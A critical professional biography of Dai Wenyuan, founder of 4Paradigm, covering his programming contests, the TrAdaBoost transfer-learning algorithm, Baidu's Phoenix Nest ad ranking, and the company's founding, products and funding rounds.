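# Dai Wenyuan: a professional biography of the founder of 4Paradigm

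## Study at Shanghai Jiao Tong and HKUST, programming contests and research on transfer learning

Dai Wenyuan (戴文渊) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder of 4Paradigm (第四范式), a Beijing company that sells companies software to build and run their own machine-learning models. He is its chairman, chief executive and general manager. As a student he won the 2005 world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and published early work on transfer learning, a way of reusing data from one task for another. He then worked on search advertising at Baidu before starting 4Paradigm. The company changed its legal name from Beijing Fourth Paradigm Technology Co., Ltd. to Phancy Group Co., Ltd. on 7 January 2026, according to Phancy Group's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The old name still appears in its web address and in the names of subsidiaries such as 4Paradigm Shenzhen.

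### School contests and the ACM Class

Dai described his schooldays to Gelonghui (格隆汇), a Chinese financial news outlet, which reported his account in two articles. In *第四范式戴文渊:我的世界只有自我目标,没有杂音*, he recalls joining a computer interest group in his second year of primary school, when he thought of a computer as much the same thing as a games console. In his first year of senior high school he won a silver medal at the national informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school pupils. The medal qualified him for direct admission to either Tsinghua University in Beijing or Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU). He chose SJTU, although Tsinghua is more famous, because he had wanted to study computing since he was small and could not choose his subject at Tsinghua.

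At SJTU he joined the ACM Class, an undergraduate computer science programme that Professor Yu Yong (俞勇) set up in 2002. Dai describes its founding as a bit of a trick. Yu wanted to train some of the best computer scientists in the world, but Dai says that many Chinese professors at the time had never seen the world's best papers and that hardly any university would have backed such a plan. SJTU had won the ICPC that year, so Yu proposed an "ACM class". The ICPC also carried the name of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) at the time, and the university assumed it was getting a contest squad. Yu took the resources, hired teachers from outside, and sent students elsewhere when others could train them better.

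Yu took SJTU teams to all but one of the programming contest world finals between 1996 and 2012 (SJTU, 2012), and the medal-winning team of 2012 came from the ACM Class. Dai received his bachelor's degree in July 2006, so if his course took the usual four years, he would have been in the ACM Class's first intake.

In the other Gelonghui article, *AI少年闖關!戴文淵:一直失敗一直成長是我最大的優點* (roughly, "always failing, always growing is my greatest strength"), Dai insists that he lost most of the contests he entered. He sat the first one in his sixth year of primary school without knowing what it was. A teacher handed him an admission slip, and he took what he thought was an exam, could not do most of the questions, and scored 28. Some years later he scored 100 in the Jiangsu provincial contest and was puzzled to hear that he had to come back the next day. The second sitting was the selection for the provincial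 team, and he was not chosen.

University also began with a loss. In his first year he made SJTU's first team, which lost to SJTU's second team in the Asian regional, so the second team went to the world final. His team reached the final in his second year and shouted slogans beforehand about winning it. By his account, they then sleepwalked through the first four of the five hours and went home without a prize. The same article credits him with three Asian regional titles, so "lost most of them" may overstate his losses, but the stories are specific and not especially flattering.

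### The 2005 world final

In the ICPC, teams of three students from the same university share one computer and have five hours to write programs that solve a set of algorithmic problems. The team that solves the most problems wins. If teams tie, the one with the lower total time ranks higher. Each solved problem adds to that total the minutes from the start of the contest until the team solved it, plus twenty minutes for every rejected attempt at it.

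The 2005 final was held on 6 April at the Pudong Shangri-La Hotel in Shanghai and had ten problems, according to CPHOF, an archive of contest results. The University of Hong Kong, whose team came twelfth, reported that 78 of 4,109 teams from 71 countries reached the final (HKU, 2005). CLIST's *Standings 29th Annual ACM ICPC World Finals* lists Bohai Yang and Shuang Zhao as Dai's teammates. Their team solved eight problems, while five teams solved seven, with Moscow State University ranked first among those five on time.

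SJTU won narrowly, with a penalty time of 1,517 minutes, the highest of all 78 teams and more than double Moscow State's 711. If Moscow State had solved an eighth problem at any point, it would almost certainly have won on penalty time. Dai remembers the Russian teams as the main opposition, and says that the third-placed team, from St Petersburg, had never lost a contest since it formed.

Dai does not make much of the title. When the interviewer counted Adam D'Angelo, later Facebook's chief technology officer and a founder of Quora, among the people he had beaten, Dai joked that D'Angelo had not taken the contest seriously enough for anyone to notice him. He added that D'Angelo had gone on to achieve more by worldly standards, so one could not say an ICPC win meant anything in particular.

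### Transfer learning

After the contest, Dai turned to research. Most machine learning at the time assumed that the examples a model learns from and the examples it is later applied to come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same mix of cases. This assumption is often false. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, describe a common situation in which someone wants to classify things in one domain but has enough labelled examples only in another, and labelling new ones costs money. Transfer learning tries to reuse whatever in the old data still holds in the new domain.

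*Boosting for Transfer Learning* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2007) uses web pages as its example. A classifier trained on last year's pages becomes less accurate as the topics on the web change, but some of those labelled pages are still good examples. Dai and his colleagues proposed labelling a small number of new pages and using them to identify which old ones are still useful. In terms that later became standard, the many old examples are the source data and the few new ones are the target data.

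Three of the paper's four authors, Dai, Gui-Rong Xue and Yu Yong, worked in Shanghai. The fourth was Yang Qiang (杨强), then a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and later a co-founder of 4Paradigm, who went on to work with Dai for years. Dai was a year past his bachelor's degree and Yang had held a doctorate since 1989, so it seems fair to call Yang a mentor as well as a co-author.

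### How TrAdaBoost works

The algorithm in the 2007 paper is called TrAdaBoost, short for Transfer AdaBoost. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, trains a simple classifier repeatedly on the same examples. After each round, it raises the weight of the examples the classifier got wrong, so the next round concentrates on them. At the end, it combines the predictions of all the classifiers by vote.

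That works when every example belongs to the task at hand, because a misclassified example is then a hard case that deserves more attention. But an old example may be misclassified because it is out of date, and giving it more weight would make the model worse. TrAdaBoost therefore raises the weight of misclassified target examples, as AdaBoost does, but lowers the weight of misclassified source examples.

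Let there be $n$ source examples, numbered $1$ to $n$, and $m$ target examples, numbered $n+1$ to $n+m$. Each example $x_i$ has a true label $c(x_i)$, either 0 or 1, and a weight $w_i^t$ in round $t$. There are $N$ rounds, and each goes like this:

1. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
2. Train the base classifier on source and target data together, using those weights. Call the result $h_t$.
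3. Measure its error on the target data only:

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m} w_i^t\,|h_t(x_i)-c(x_i)|}{\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m} w_i^t}$$

4. Compute two factors, $\beta_t = \varepsilon_t/(1-\varepsilon_t)$ for the target data and $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln n/N})$ for the source data. The error $\varepsilon_t$ has to stay below one half.
5. Update the weights:

$$w_i^{t+1} = \begin{cases} w_i^t\,\beta^{\,|h_t(x_i)-c(x_i)|} & \text{for source examples}\\ w_i^t\,\beta_t^{-|h_t(x_i)-c(x_i)|} & \text{for target examples}\end{cases}$$

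The exponent is 0 when the classifier is right, which leaves the weight unchanged. When the classifier is wrong, the exponent is 1 for a source example and −1 for a target example. Since $\beta$ and $\beta_t$ are both below one, misclassified source examples lose weight and misclassified target examples gain it.

With 1,000 source examples and 100 rounds, $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln 1000/100})$, or about 0.73, in every round. A source example that the classifier gets wrong five times keeps $0.73^5$ of its weight, about 21%, before the weights are rescaled. The factor for target examples depends on that round's error. An error of 0.2 gives $\beta_t = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so a single mistake multiplies a target example's weight by 4.

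The final classifier uses only the later half of the rounds. It outputs 1 when

$$\prod_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \beta_t^{-h_t(x)} \;\ge\; \prod_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \beta_t^{-1/2}$$

and 0 otherwise. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary weighted vote in which each round counts for $\ln(1/\beta_t)$. A round with a target error of 0.2 has about 3.4 times the say of a round with an error of 0.4.

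The method drops the early rounds because bad source examples still have much of their weight then. Dai and colleagues show that the average weighted loss on the source data over the later half of the rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also carry over AdaBoost's guarantee that error on the target training examples keeps falling as long as each round does better than chance.

These guarantees are limited. One of the theorems, which comes from Freund and Schapire, bounds the average loss on the source data by the loss of the best single source example plus $\sqrt{2\ln n/N} + \ln n/N$. For $n = 1{,}000$ examples and $N = 100$ rounds, the added term is about 0.44, where the maximum possible loss is 1. The theorems also don't guarantee that the source data will help. "Boosting for Transfer Learning" states that TrAdaBoost does not always beat plain AdaBoost, because the quality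 of the source data is not certain.

### Test results and a later correction

Dai and colleagues built nine test tasks. Eight use text: three from the 20 Newsgroups collection, two from SRAA (postings about real and simulated cars and aircraft) and three from Reuters news stories. The ninth is to predict whether a mushroom is edible. To make the source and target data differ, they split the text by subcategory, so both sets might contain posts about recreation, but about different kinds. They split the mushrooms by stalk shape.

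The base classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They compared TrAdaBoost with an SVM trained on the target data alone, an SVM trained on the source and target data together, and a 2004 method by Wu and Dietterich for learning with low-quality extra data. They used one labelled target example for every hundred source examples, or about 37 target examples in the first newsgroup task. The figures below are error rates in per cent, averaged over ten random repeats.

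| Task | Target only | Pooled | Wu and Dietterich | TrAdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreation vs talk | 22.2 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Recreation vs science | 24.0 | 16.4 | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| Science vs talk | 23.4 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| Cars vs aviation | 13.1 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 9.6 |
| Real vs simulated | 14.0 | 21.9 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Organisations vs people | 49.4 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| Organisations vs places | 42.3 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 31.5 |
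| People vs places | 41.2 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 21.6 |
| Edible vs poisonous | 12.7 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 7.1 |

TrAdaBoost has the lowest error in every row, though on organisations vs people it beats simply pooling the old and new data by only half a point. In four of the nine tasks, adding the old data to an ordinary SVM made it less accurate than using the few new examples alone, which researchers call negative transfer. TrAdaBoost used the same old data in those tasks and had a lower error than the SVM did either way.

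They also tried a harder setting with only two labelled target examples, one of each class. The base classifier was a transductive SVM, which also learns from the unlabelled test examples. On recreation vs science, the error fell to 1.3%, from 6.7% with target data alone and 6.2% with pooling.

TrAdaBoost's advantage depends on target data being scarce. On the people vs places task, Dai and his co-authors gradually raised the number of target examples to half the number of source examples. TrAdaBoost beat the target-only SVM while the ratio of target to source examples was below about 0.1, but did slightly worse above 0.2. At that point, there was enough target data to learn from directly, and the noise in the source data outweighed its benefit. The algorithm also converged slowly, needing at least 50 rounds on that task.

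The results in the table may not generalise well, because Dai and his co-authors created the gap between source and target data themselves by splitting existing collections. The table also does not show how much the results varied across the ten repeats. It leaves out plain AdaBoost because they found that it hardly improved on a single SVM.

The most telling criticism came four years later, when Al-Stouhi and Reddy (2011) showed in *Adaptive Boosting for Transfer Learning Using Dynamic Updates* that the rescaling in step 1 reduces the weight of source examples even when the classifier gets them right. Before rescaling, the correctly classified target examples keep their weight, a share $1-\varepsilon_t$ of the target total. The weight of the misclassified ones, a share $\varepsilon_t$, grows by a factor of $(1-\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ and so also comes to $1-\varepsilon_t$. The total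 target weight therefore grows by a factor of $2(1-\varepsilon_t)$, which is more than one whenever the error is below one half. No source weight grows, so the source data always has a smaller share after rescaling.

This compounds fast. If 10 target examples are added to the 1,000 source examples from earlier, with equal starting weights and a target error of 0.2 in every round, the target group's total weight grows by a factor of 1.6 each round. After ten rounds it outweighs all 1,000 source examples, even if the classifier has labeled every one of them correctly each time. By round 50, when the voting starts, the source data holds about one part in a hundred million of the total weight. The error in real runs is not constant, but Al-Stouhi and Reddy found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 source and 200 target examples. With 30 rounds and a target error of about 0.1, the source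 data's weight had practically vanished before the voting rounds.

They fix this by multiplying every source weight by $2(1-\varepsilon_t)$ in each round, so that both groups grow together and only the source examples that the classifier gets wrong lose relative weight. The derivation assumes that the classifier gets every source example right. They acknowledge that this will not hold on real data, but show that the assumption becomes a better approximation as the number of rounds rises. They report better classification on several real datasets. Yao and Doretto addressed a different limit, already noted in the 2007 paper, by extending TrAdaBoost to learn from several sources instead of only one at a time.

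### Other papers and the claim to third place

Dai published steadily as a student. *Transferring Naive Bayes Classifiers for Text Classification* (2007), written with Xue and colleagues, adapted a simple probabilistic text classifier to the same problem, using the measured distance between the old and new data to set their relative weight. *Self-Taught Clustering* (2008) used no labels and drew on a large unlabelled collection to help group a small one. *Translated Learning* (2008) transferred knowledge between different kinds of data, using labelled text to help classify images. Chen Yuqiang, now 4Paradigm's chief research scientist, was a co-author of that paper.

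4Paradigm claims on its website's *Core Leadership* page that Dai ranks third in the world for academic influence in transfer learning, "according to Google Scholar". It gives no date, citation count or method for the ranking.

Google Scholar does not publish a ranking of influence by field. It lists researchers who have tagged their profiles with a given topic, in order of total citations. The company's "third" seems most likely to come from such a list. If so, the rank is based on citations to everything a person has written, on any subject. It also leaves out anyone without a profile or with different tags, and it changes over time. Nobody can check the claim as it stands, and it should carry little weight. Dai's biography in the annual report, a stock exchange filing, calls him "a renowned scholar in AI" and omits the rank.

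Better evidence that the work mattered comes from outside the company. Writing in 2011 to criticise TrAdaBoost, Al-Stouhi and Reddy of Wayne State University called it "the first and most popular" transfer learning method of its type. Their judgement covers only one algorithm in one branch of the field.

### The degrees

According to Phancy Group, Dai completed a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology at SJTU in July 2006, a master's in computer application technology there in March 2009, and a doctorate in computer science and engineering at HKUST in June 2020.

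The eleven-year gap fits what he told Gelonghui about the ACM Class. He said that a large share of its students dropped out instead of graduating, and that he was one of them, having quit a doctorate. He explained that people working towards a goal find they need to be somewhere else to pursue it, and could miss the chance if they stayed for the degree. He gave neither a date nor a university. He started at Baidu in May 2009, two months after his master's degree, so he probably left the doctorate around then. In the same interview he called degrees a worldly matter that need not count for much.

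Dai still earned a doctorate. HKUST announced his proposal defence in September 2019 and his thesis defence that November, when he had been chief executive of 4Paradigm for more than four years. *Lower the Barrier of Machine Learning* names three obstacles to using machine learning: too little data, poor features (the measured properties that a model takes as input) and too few data scientists. Dai addresses all three with meta learning, in which a system uses its experience of earlier learning tasks to set up a new one. He applies it to transfer learning and to AutoML, software that automates the choice of features, models and settings. Because borrowing data from elsewhere can expose private information, he also designed a learning algorithm meant to work without access to that information.

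Yang Qiang was at HKUST during this period too. The annual report lists him as chair professor and head of its computer science department from November 2014 to August 2023, and as a director of 4Paradigm since November 2016.

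## Baidu, Huawei and the founding of 4Paradigm, 2009 to 2015

Dai worked at Baidu, China's largest search engine, from May 2009 to May 2013. As Chief Research and Development Architect, he was responsible for researching, developing and managing the search advertising system, according to Phancy Group. Baidu calls that system Phoenix Nest (凤巢). *Tree-based Text-Vision BERT for Video Search in Baidu Video Advertising* (2022) describes it as one of Baidu's most important sources of revenue.

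Baidu had no AI department for Dai to join. In a 2024 interview, Gelonghui's *Why did Dai Wenyuan resign from Baidu at the peak*, he recalls that the company picked him out as a promising student and let him choose where to work. He expected AI to need a lot of money, so he chose advertising, where he could measure AI's value directly.

### How Phoenix Nest ranks advertisements

Baidu had auctioned search advertisements since September 2001. Advertisers bid a price per click, starting at 0.10 yuan, and the highest bidder got the best place. *Story of Phoenix Nest* (Liu, 2016), a set of slides from inside Baidu with figures up to mid-2011, explains why the company gave this up. A high bid did not necessarily mean a good advertisement or even high revenue, since advertisers paid only when somebody clicked. Baidu tried patches such as a quality score and a reserve price, decided they did not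 work, and began planning a replacement in 2008.

Phoenix Nest multiplied each bid by a measure of quality. The core task of any such system is predicting the click-through rate, or how likely a user is to click a given advertisement. In the simplest version, advertiser $i$ bids $b_i$ per click, the engine predicts a click probability $p_i$, and the advertisement with the highest $b_i \times p_i$ wins. Liu notes that the real formula was more complicated.

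Suppose two florists want to appear when someone searches for roses. Florist A bids 5 yuan, and 1% of people who see its advertisement click on it. Florist B bids 3 yuan, and 3% click. Both the old system and Phoenix Nest used a generalised second-price auction, in which the winner pays just enough to keep its place.

- If Baidu ranks by bid alone, A wins and pays B's bid of 3 yuan a click. A thousand showings bring 10 clicks and 30 yuan.
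- If Baidu ranks by bid times click probability, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.09, so B wins. B pays the price at which its score would equal A's, which is 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67 yuan a click. A thousand showings bring 30 clicks and 50 yuan.

Baidu earns two-thirds more in the second case, although the price per click has nearly halved. But it has to know the click rates in advance. If its model wrongly puts B's rate at 1.5%, B's score falls to 0.045 and A wins again, this time at 4.50 yuan a click. A thousand showings then earn 45 yuan instead of 50 and get 10 clicks instead of 30. Baidu was serving billions of searches a day by the time of Liu's talk, so such small errors added up.

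Liu reports that human evaluators found the advertisements significantly more relevant after the launch, and that rising click-through rates became the main reason revenue per thousand showings grew. Advertisers also found the system harder to understand and came to depend more on customer service and specialist agencies.

### Larger models and neural networks

Around 2010, Baidu adopted a logistic regression model for click prediction and spread it over many machines, according to Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Hierarchical GPU Parameter Server for Massive Scale Deep Learning Ads Systems*. Logistic regression adds up evidence and converts the sum into a probability:

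$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

Each feature $x_j$ is 1 if some fact holds (for example, the query contains "roses" or the advertisement is florist B's) and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights $w_j$ from records of past clicks. If $w_0$ is −4 and no other feature applies, the predicted click rate is about 1.8%. One feature with a weight of 0.6 raises it to about 3.2%.

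Because the model only adds up the weights of its features, it cannot learn the joint effect of two facts unless engineers create a separate feature for the combination. The number of these features grows very quickly as engineers combine queries, advertisements and users. By 2015, Baidu's logistic regression model for web search had about 199 billion non-zero weights.

No single machine could hold a model of that size in memory, so Baidu split the weights across a cluster, typically of 150 machines. Each machine read a batch of click records, fetched the weights those records involved, calculated corrections, and sent them back to the machines that stored those weights. This worked because each showing of an advertisement involved only a tiny fraction of the features.

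Baidu has used deep neural networks for the same task since 2013. The network turns the active features into short lists of numbers, then passes these through layers that can learn combinations without an engineer specifying each one. Zhao and colleagues give test results from 2015, measured by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. The AUC rose from 0.7458 with logistic regression to 0.7670 with a neural network on web search advertisements, and from 0.7112 to 0.7470 on image search.

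Zhao and colleagues state that even a 0.1% drop in AUC would noticeably reduce Baidu's revenue, and the improvement on web search was about twenty times that. On image search, a neural network that they had compressed to 14.6 million weights matched a logistic regression model with 32 billion, so the gains did not come simply from having more weights.

Baidu seems to have been early in using neural networks to predict clicks on ads. *Using Neural Networks for Click Prediction of Sponsored Search* (2014), which concerns the Russian search engine Yandex, names logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the popular models and cites only one earlier paper that had applied neural networks to the problem. Other companies may have been using them without publishing the work.

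### Dai's share of the credit

Baidu began developing Phoenix Nest before Dai arrived. Liu dates the first beta test to October 2008, when Dai was still a master's student, and the opening to customers to April 2009, the month before he joined. The company's website calls him the system's former chief architect. He may well have come to hold that job, but Baidu had decided to rank ads by more than the bid before he joined.

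The timing of the machine learning work inside the system matches his years at Baidu much better. According to Liu, all customers moved to Phoenix Nest in December 2009, and all the internal algorithms followed in 2010. The large logistic regression model also arrived in roughly 2010. Dai says his team had one or two people and the slowest machines in the company, which other teams no longer wanted. By his account, they often waited until late at night to run their jobs on other teams' idle machines, and built what he calls the first version of the AI system this way.

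Dai's part in Baidu's neural networks is less clear. Baidu started using them in 2013 and he left that May, so he could have overseen the early work but little of what followed. Chen Yuqiang, his co-author on *Translated Learning*, was a senior engineer at Baidu from April 2012 to May 2014, and 4Paradigm credits Chen with helping to design the deep learning system. It credits another colleague, Hu Shiwei, with pioneering the use of AI in Baidu's advertising and search. Dai is not an author of the fullest technical history of the system, a paper by Zhao and colleagues at Baidu.

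Shen Wenchao, an executive director at the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, says that Dai's team brought machine learning into Baidu's advertising with great success (Sinovation Ventures, 2023). Shen had worked at Baidu and was in a position to know, but he was also celebrating the stock market listing of 4Paradigm, in which his firm had invested early.

Gelonghui (格隆汇) adds that Dai reached Baidu's T10 rank within three years and won the company's highest award, worth US$1 million. It also credits him with building China's "earliest and largest" commercial machine learning system, but doesn't compare it with any other. It calls him the technical lead of the "beehive" (蜂巢) strategy, which is almost certainly a mistake for Phoenix Nest, whose Chinese name is pronounced the same except for the tone of the first syllable.

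Zhang (2018) writes in *One Way Dream, One Way Survival, The Moon and Sixpence Question* that Dai "enabled Baidu to grow its revenues by 8 times in 4 years", but gives no source for the figure. The article quotes an interview that Dai gave the same outlet in 2017, so the figure may have come from him or from 4Paradigm. Dai's biography in the annual report does not include it.

Even if Baidu's revenue did grow that fast, one engineer's work cannot account for all of the growth. By Liu's figures, the number of internet users in China rose from 338 million in June 2009 to 485 million two years later. Google, Baidu's main rival, moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010. Better click prediction surely helped, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it contributed, let alone how much of that was due to Dai.

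### The Huawei post

The company's website also describes Dai as a former principal scientist of Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory, but gives no dates. The annual report lists no job between Baidu, which he left in May 2013, and 4Paradigm, where he started in January 2015. Nor does the draft listing document that the company filed in 2023, when it was called Fourth Paradigm. If Dai worked at Huawei, it was presumably during those twenty months.

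The post is plausible because Yang Qiang, Dai's co-author on the transfer learning papers, was at Huawei from June 2012 to October 2014 and was the laboratory's founding head. Zhang goes further than the website and calls Dai a former director of the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with Yang's position there.

It is unclear why the filings omit Dai's post at Huawei. Yang's biography in the same annual report gives his years at Huawei, so the company was not avoiding the name. The report also credits Dai with about 17 years in the AI industry, a total that works only if the count runs from May 2009 without a break, so whoever wrote it evidently counted the missing months as work in AI. A short or part-time appointment at Huawei would fit all of this, but so would some months spent preparing a company. Neither the website nor Zhang cites a paper, patent or announcement that places Dai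 at the laboratory, so for now the evidence for the post is largely the company's own statement.

In the Gelonghui interview, Dai explains why he left Baidu. By 2012, he felt he had done what he came to do, which was to show that AI could create value for industry, and he now wanted it to create value for society as a whole instead of for one company. This explains why he started 4Paradigm better than it explains why he first moved to Huawei, another large company. He does not mention Huawei in the interview, so he gives no reason for leaving it.

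### Registration, first shareholders and early team

Most accounts have Dai founding 4Paradigm in 2014. The company's website does, and TechNode (2018) names him and Yang Qiang as the founders. The filings give a more complicated sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2014 | Dai's wife, Ms. Wu, registers the company in Beijing as its only equity holder |
| November 2014 | Yang Qiang joins as chief science consultant |
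| December 2014 | The company launches its first product, version 1.0 of the Sage Platform |
| January 2015 | Dai joins as chief executive |
| March 2015 | Chen Yuqiang joins from ByteDance |
| 15 May 2015 | Dai becomes a shareholder, with 51% |
| August 2015 | Dai becomes chairman |

On paper, Dai had neither a job nor a share in the company in 2014. Ms. Wu had spent about five years at Baidu as a senior investment manager. The listing document does not explain why she, rather than Dai, registered the company, but it states that she took no part in day-to-day management during the years it covers.

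The registered capital was 5 million yuan. In China, this is the amount shareholders commit to pay in, not necessarily cash the company holds. In May 2015 the company raised it to 10,204,100 yuan, and Dai took up the whole increase, which gave him 51.0001% and left Ms. Wu with 48.9999%. Her stake later shrank, and in April 2021 she transferred the last 8.11% to Dai without payment, in what the listing document calls a familial arrangement. She had not yet paid in the capital for those shares.

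The date of the first product suggests that work on the company began earlier than the formal record shows. Someone had to write the software before December 2014, when neither Dai nor Chen had officially joined and Yang had been advising for a month at most. Dai was probably already working on the company by then. If so, it is fair to call him the founder and to date the founding to 2014, even though the company was registered in his wife's name.

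Zhang instead dates the founding to May 2015. Dai became a shareholder that month and the company set up a subsidiary called 4Paradigm Beijing, so the later date may come from one of those events.

Much of the early team had worked at Baidu. Chen had left Baidu for ByteDance, where he spent ten months as an architect, and Hu Shiwei had gone from Baidu to the property company Lianjia before joining 4Paradigm. When Sinovation Ventures invested in 2015, 4Paradigm had one customer and orders worth a few hundred thousand yuan. Shen's argument for investing was that other industries could use what Dai had learned on Phoenix Nest. He expected finance to come first, because banks had digitised early and would see the returns quickly.

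### The name

The name 4Paradigm (第四范式, "fourth paradigm") almost certainly comes from the American computer scientist Jim Gray. Gray argued that science, after experiment, theory and computer simulation, was entering a fourth paradigm, in which researchers make discoveries by analysing very large amounts of data. After his death in 2007, colleagues developed the idea in a book of essays, *The Fourth Paradigm*, which Microsoft Research's *Living in The Fourth Paradigm* presents as a starting point for carrying on his legacy. The phrase suits a company that says it helps customers "uncover hidden patterns in data", though Dai does not explain the name in the Gelonghui interview.

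## Building 4Paradigm up to its stock market listing, 2015 to 2023

4Paradigm found its first customers in finance, where in 2015 it began building software that recommends financial products. Retailers followed in 2018, energy companies in 2019 and manufacturers in 2020. The company wanted customers to build such systems themselves. EqualOcean's *4Paradigm lowering bar for AI products to push large-scale adoption* says the company believed that AI could not become mainstream while only a few scientists and specialists had mastered it. Zhang reports that Dai told an interviewer in February 2017 that non-specialists could get professional results from the platform after two or three weeks' training.

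### The Sage Platform and AutoML

That platform is Sage (先知), which customers mostly install on their own servers. *Global Offering*, Fourth Paradigm's prospectus of 18 September 2023, describes an operating system that manages data and computing power, with two sets of tools on top. HyperCycle requires no programming, while Sage Studio is for developers. From June 2019 the company also sold SageOne, a server with the software preinstalled. It charges a fixed software licence fee for each processor core the customer needs.

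AutoML takes over much of the specialist's work. 4Paradigm's *Awards and Achievements* lists automated feature engineering and automated model search among the company's research areas. Feature engineering includes combining facts into new features, as Baidu's engineers did for Phoenix Nest. A bank table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs of columns and 161,700 triples, far too many to try by hand. AutoML software typically generates candidate features and models, trains them on one part of the data, scores them on another part, and keeps the best.

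The prospectus gives the example of a hypothetical bank that wants its mobile app to recommend financial products:

1. Staff pick a suitable template.
2. They load behaviour data (customers, products and sales records) and feedback data (what customers decided to buy).
3. They choose which data to use for learning and which for evaluation, and how much computing power to spend. The software then selects algorithms and builds the models.
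4. They launch the finished model with one click.

The bank still has to decide what to predict, connect its systems and have good records of past outcomes. In a report on the SageOne launch, *Era of AI Scalability Begins, Financial Institutions Taking the Lead*, Wang (2019) lists several obstacles to adoption. The first is a lack of AI specialists, which the platform was supposed to get around.

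The company's revenue also suggests that many customers wanted help. Custom development and other services, which 4Paradigm prices mainly by labour, grew from 34% of revenue in 2020 to 52% in 2022. The number of software licence customers fell from 96 to 88 in 2022.

### A bank's fraud model

The best-documented customer is "Bank A", one of China's largest state-owned banks, which started working with 4Paradigm in 2017 and bought about 20 million yuan of its products in 2018. The bank had been using rules written by experts to catch fraudulent transactions.

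Bank A used Sage Studio to combine transaction records, account information and past fraud cases. It extracted and recombined features from this data, then used AutoML to train a logistic regression model, the type Baidu had used to predict clicks. The model estimates the risk that a transaction is fraudulent, and the bank's application uses the estimate to identify and stop suspicious transactions.

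Fourth Paradigm puts the model's accuracy at about 83%, "over three times more accurate" than the expert rules. It attributes this to "an internal test" and does not specify whether the bank or 4Paradigm ran it.

The figure is also hard to interpret. Fraud is rare, so a model that never flags anything would be right well over 99% of the time. "Accuracy" here probably means either the share of flagged transactions that were fraudulent or the share of frauds that the model caught. These are very different measures, and a bank can usually improve one while worsening the other by changing how readily the model flags transactions.

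Wang gives an even less plausible figure from the 2019 launch, that the recognition rate for credit card fraud had "increased 268 times". If so, the old system could have recognised at most 0.4% of frauds. "268 times" may be a mistake for 268%, which would be close to Bank A's result.

In the prospectus's more modest retail example, a chain store operator that used Sage to personalise its recommendations increased the average amount per customer transaction by 2%. Fourth Paradigm does not mention a control group, so other changes at the shops may account for some of the increase. The company lists transfer learning, Dai's research field, among its core technologies but does not mention it in any of the prospectus's four case studies.

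### Expert rules, learned rules and VC dimension

In these years, Dai urged companies to make the same change as Bank A, from relying on rules that experts write to using models that learn far more rules from data. An expert might write a rule to hold any transfer of more than 50,000 yuan made to a new payee after midnight, but people can write and maintain only a limited number of such rules. A model can give a small weight to each of millions of conditions and combinations, including many that no expert would think of.

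Dai spoke at the launch on 20 June 2019, where, according to Wang, 4Paradigm named VC dimension as part of its core competency. The term is named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a type of model is the largest number of points that, in at least one arrangement, it can label in every possible yes-or-no way. A straight line can separate three points on a page in all eight ways if they are not in a row. No arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension of straight lines on a page is three. For a linear model with $k$ features, it is $k+1$.

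A higher VC dimension lets a model fit more complex patterns, but also makes it easier to fit accidents in the data. A standard bound describes the trade-off. For a model type of VC dimension $d$ trained on $n$ examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln\frac{2n}{d}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is 0.63 for 10,000 examples, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The term falls to 0.09 for a million examples and 0.01 for 100 million. If $d$ rises to a million, it is still 0.25 with 100 million examples. The bound covers the worst case and real models often do much better, but Dai's argument depends on having a lot of data, which favours large banks and retailers over small firms.

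It also needs stable conditions, because the bound assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Dai's transfer learning research set out to relax that assumption. Fraudsters change their methods once a bank starts blocking them, so a fraud model needs regular retraining on newly confirmed cases. Expert rules go out of date too, but an expert can write a rule for a new trick after seeing it once. 4Paradigm's anti-fraud product combines machine learning with expert rules, which seems more sensible than replacing the rules entirely.

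At the launch, Dai presented a strategy he called "1+N". A company should first use AI to gain a definite advantage in its core business (the 1), then apply AI to many other uses on the same platform (the N). Wang reports that the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) had developed more than 20 uses that year and planned another 120 for 2020.

### Eleven funding rounds

4Paradigm raised money eleven times before it listed. The amounts and valuations below come from the prospectus, and each valuation includes the new money.

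| Round | Date agreed | Amount raised | Valuation (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | August 2015 | US$4.0 million | 27 |
| A-1 | January 2016 | US$3.5 million | 70 |
| A-2 | July 2016 | 86 million yuan | 140 |
| B-1 | November 2017 | US$35 million | 435 |
| B-2 | December 2017 | US$12 million | 447 |
| C | October 2018 | US$157.6 million | 1,158 |
| C-1 | July 2019 | US$20.5 million | 1,521 |
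| C-2 | December 2019 | US$50 million | 1,850 |
| D | November 2020 | US$700 million | 2,900 |
| D+ | April 2021 | 325 million yuan | 2,950 |
| D+2 | June 2021 | 25 million yuan | 2,952 |

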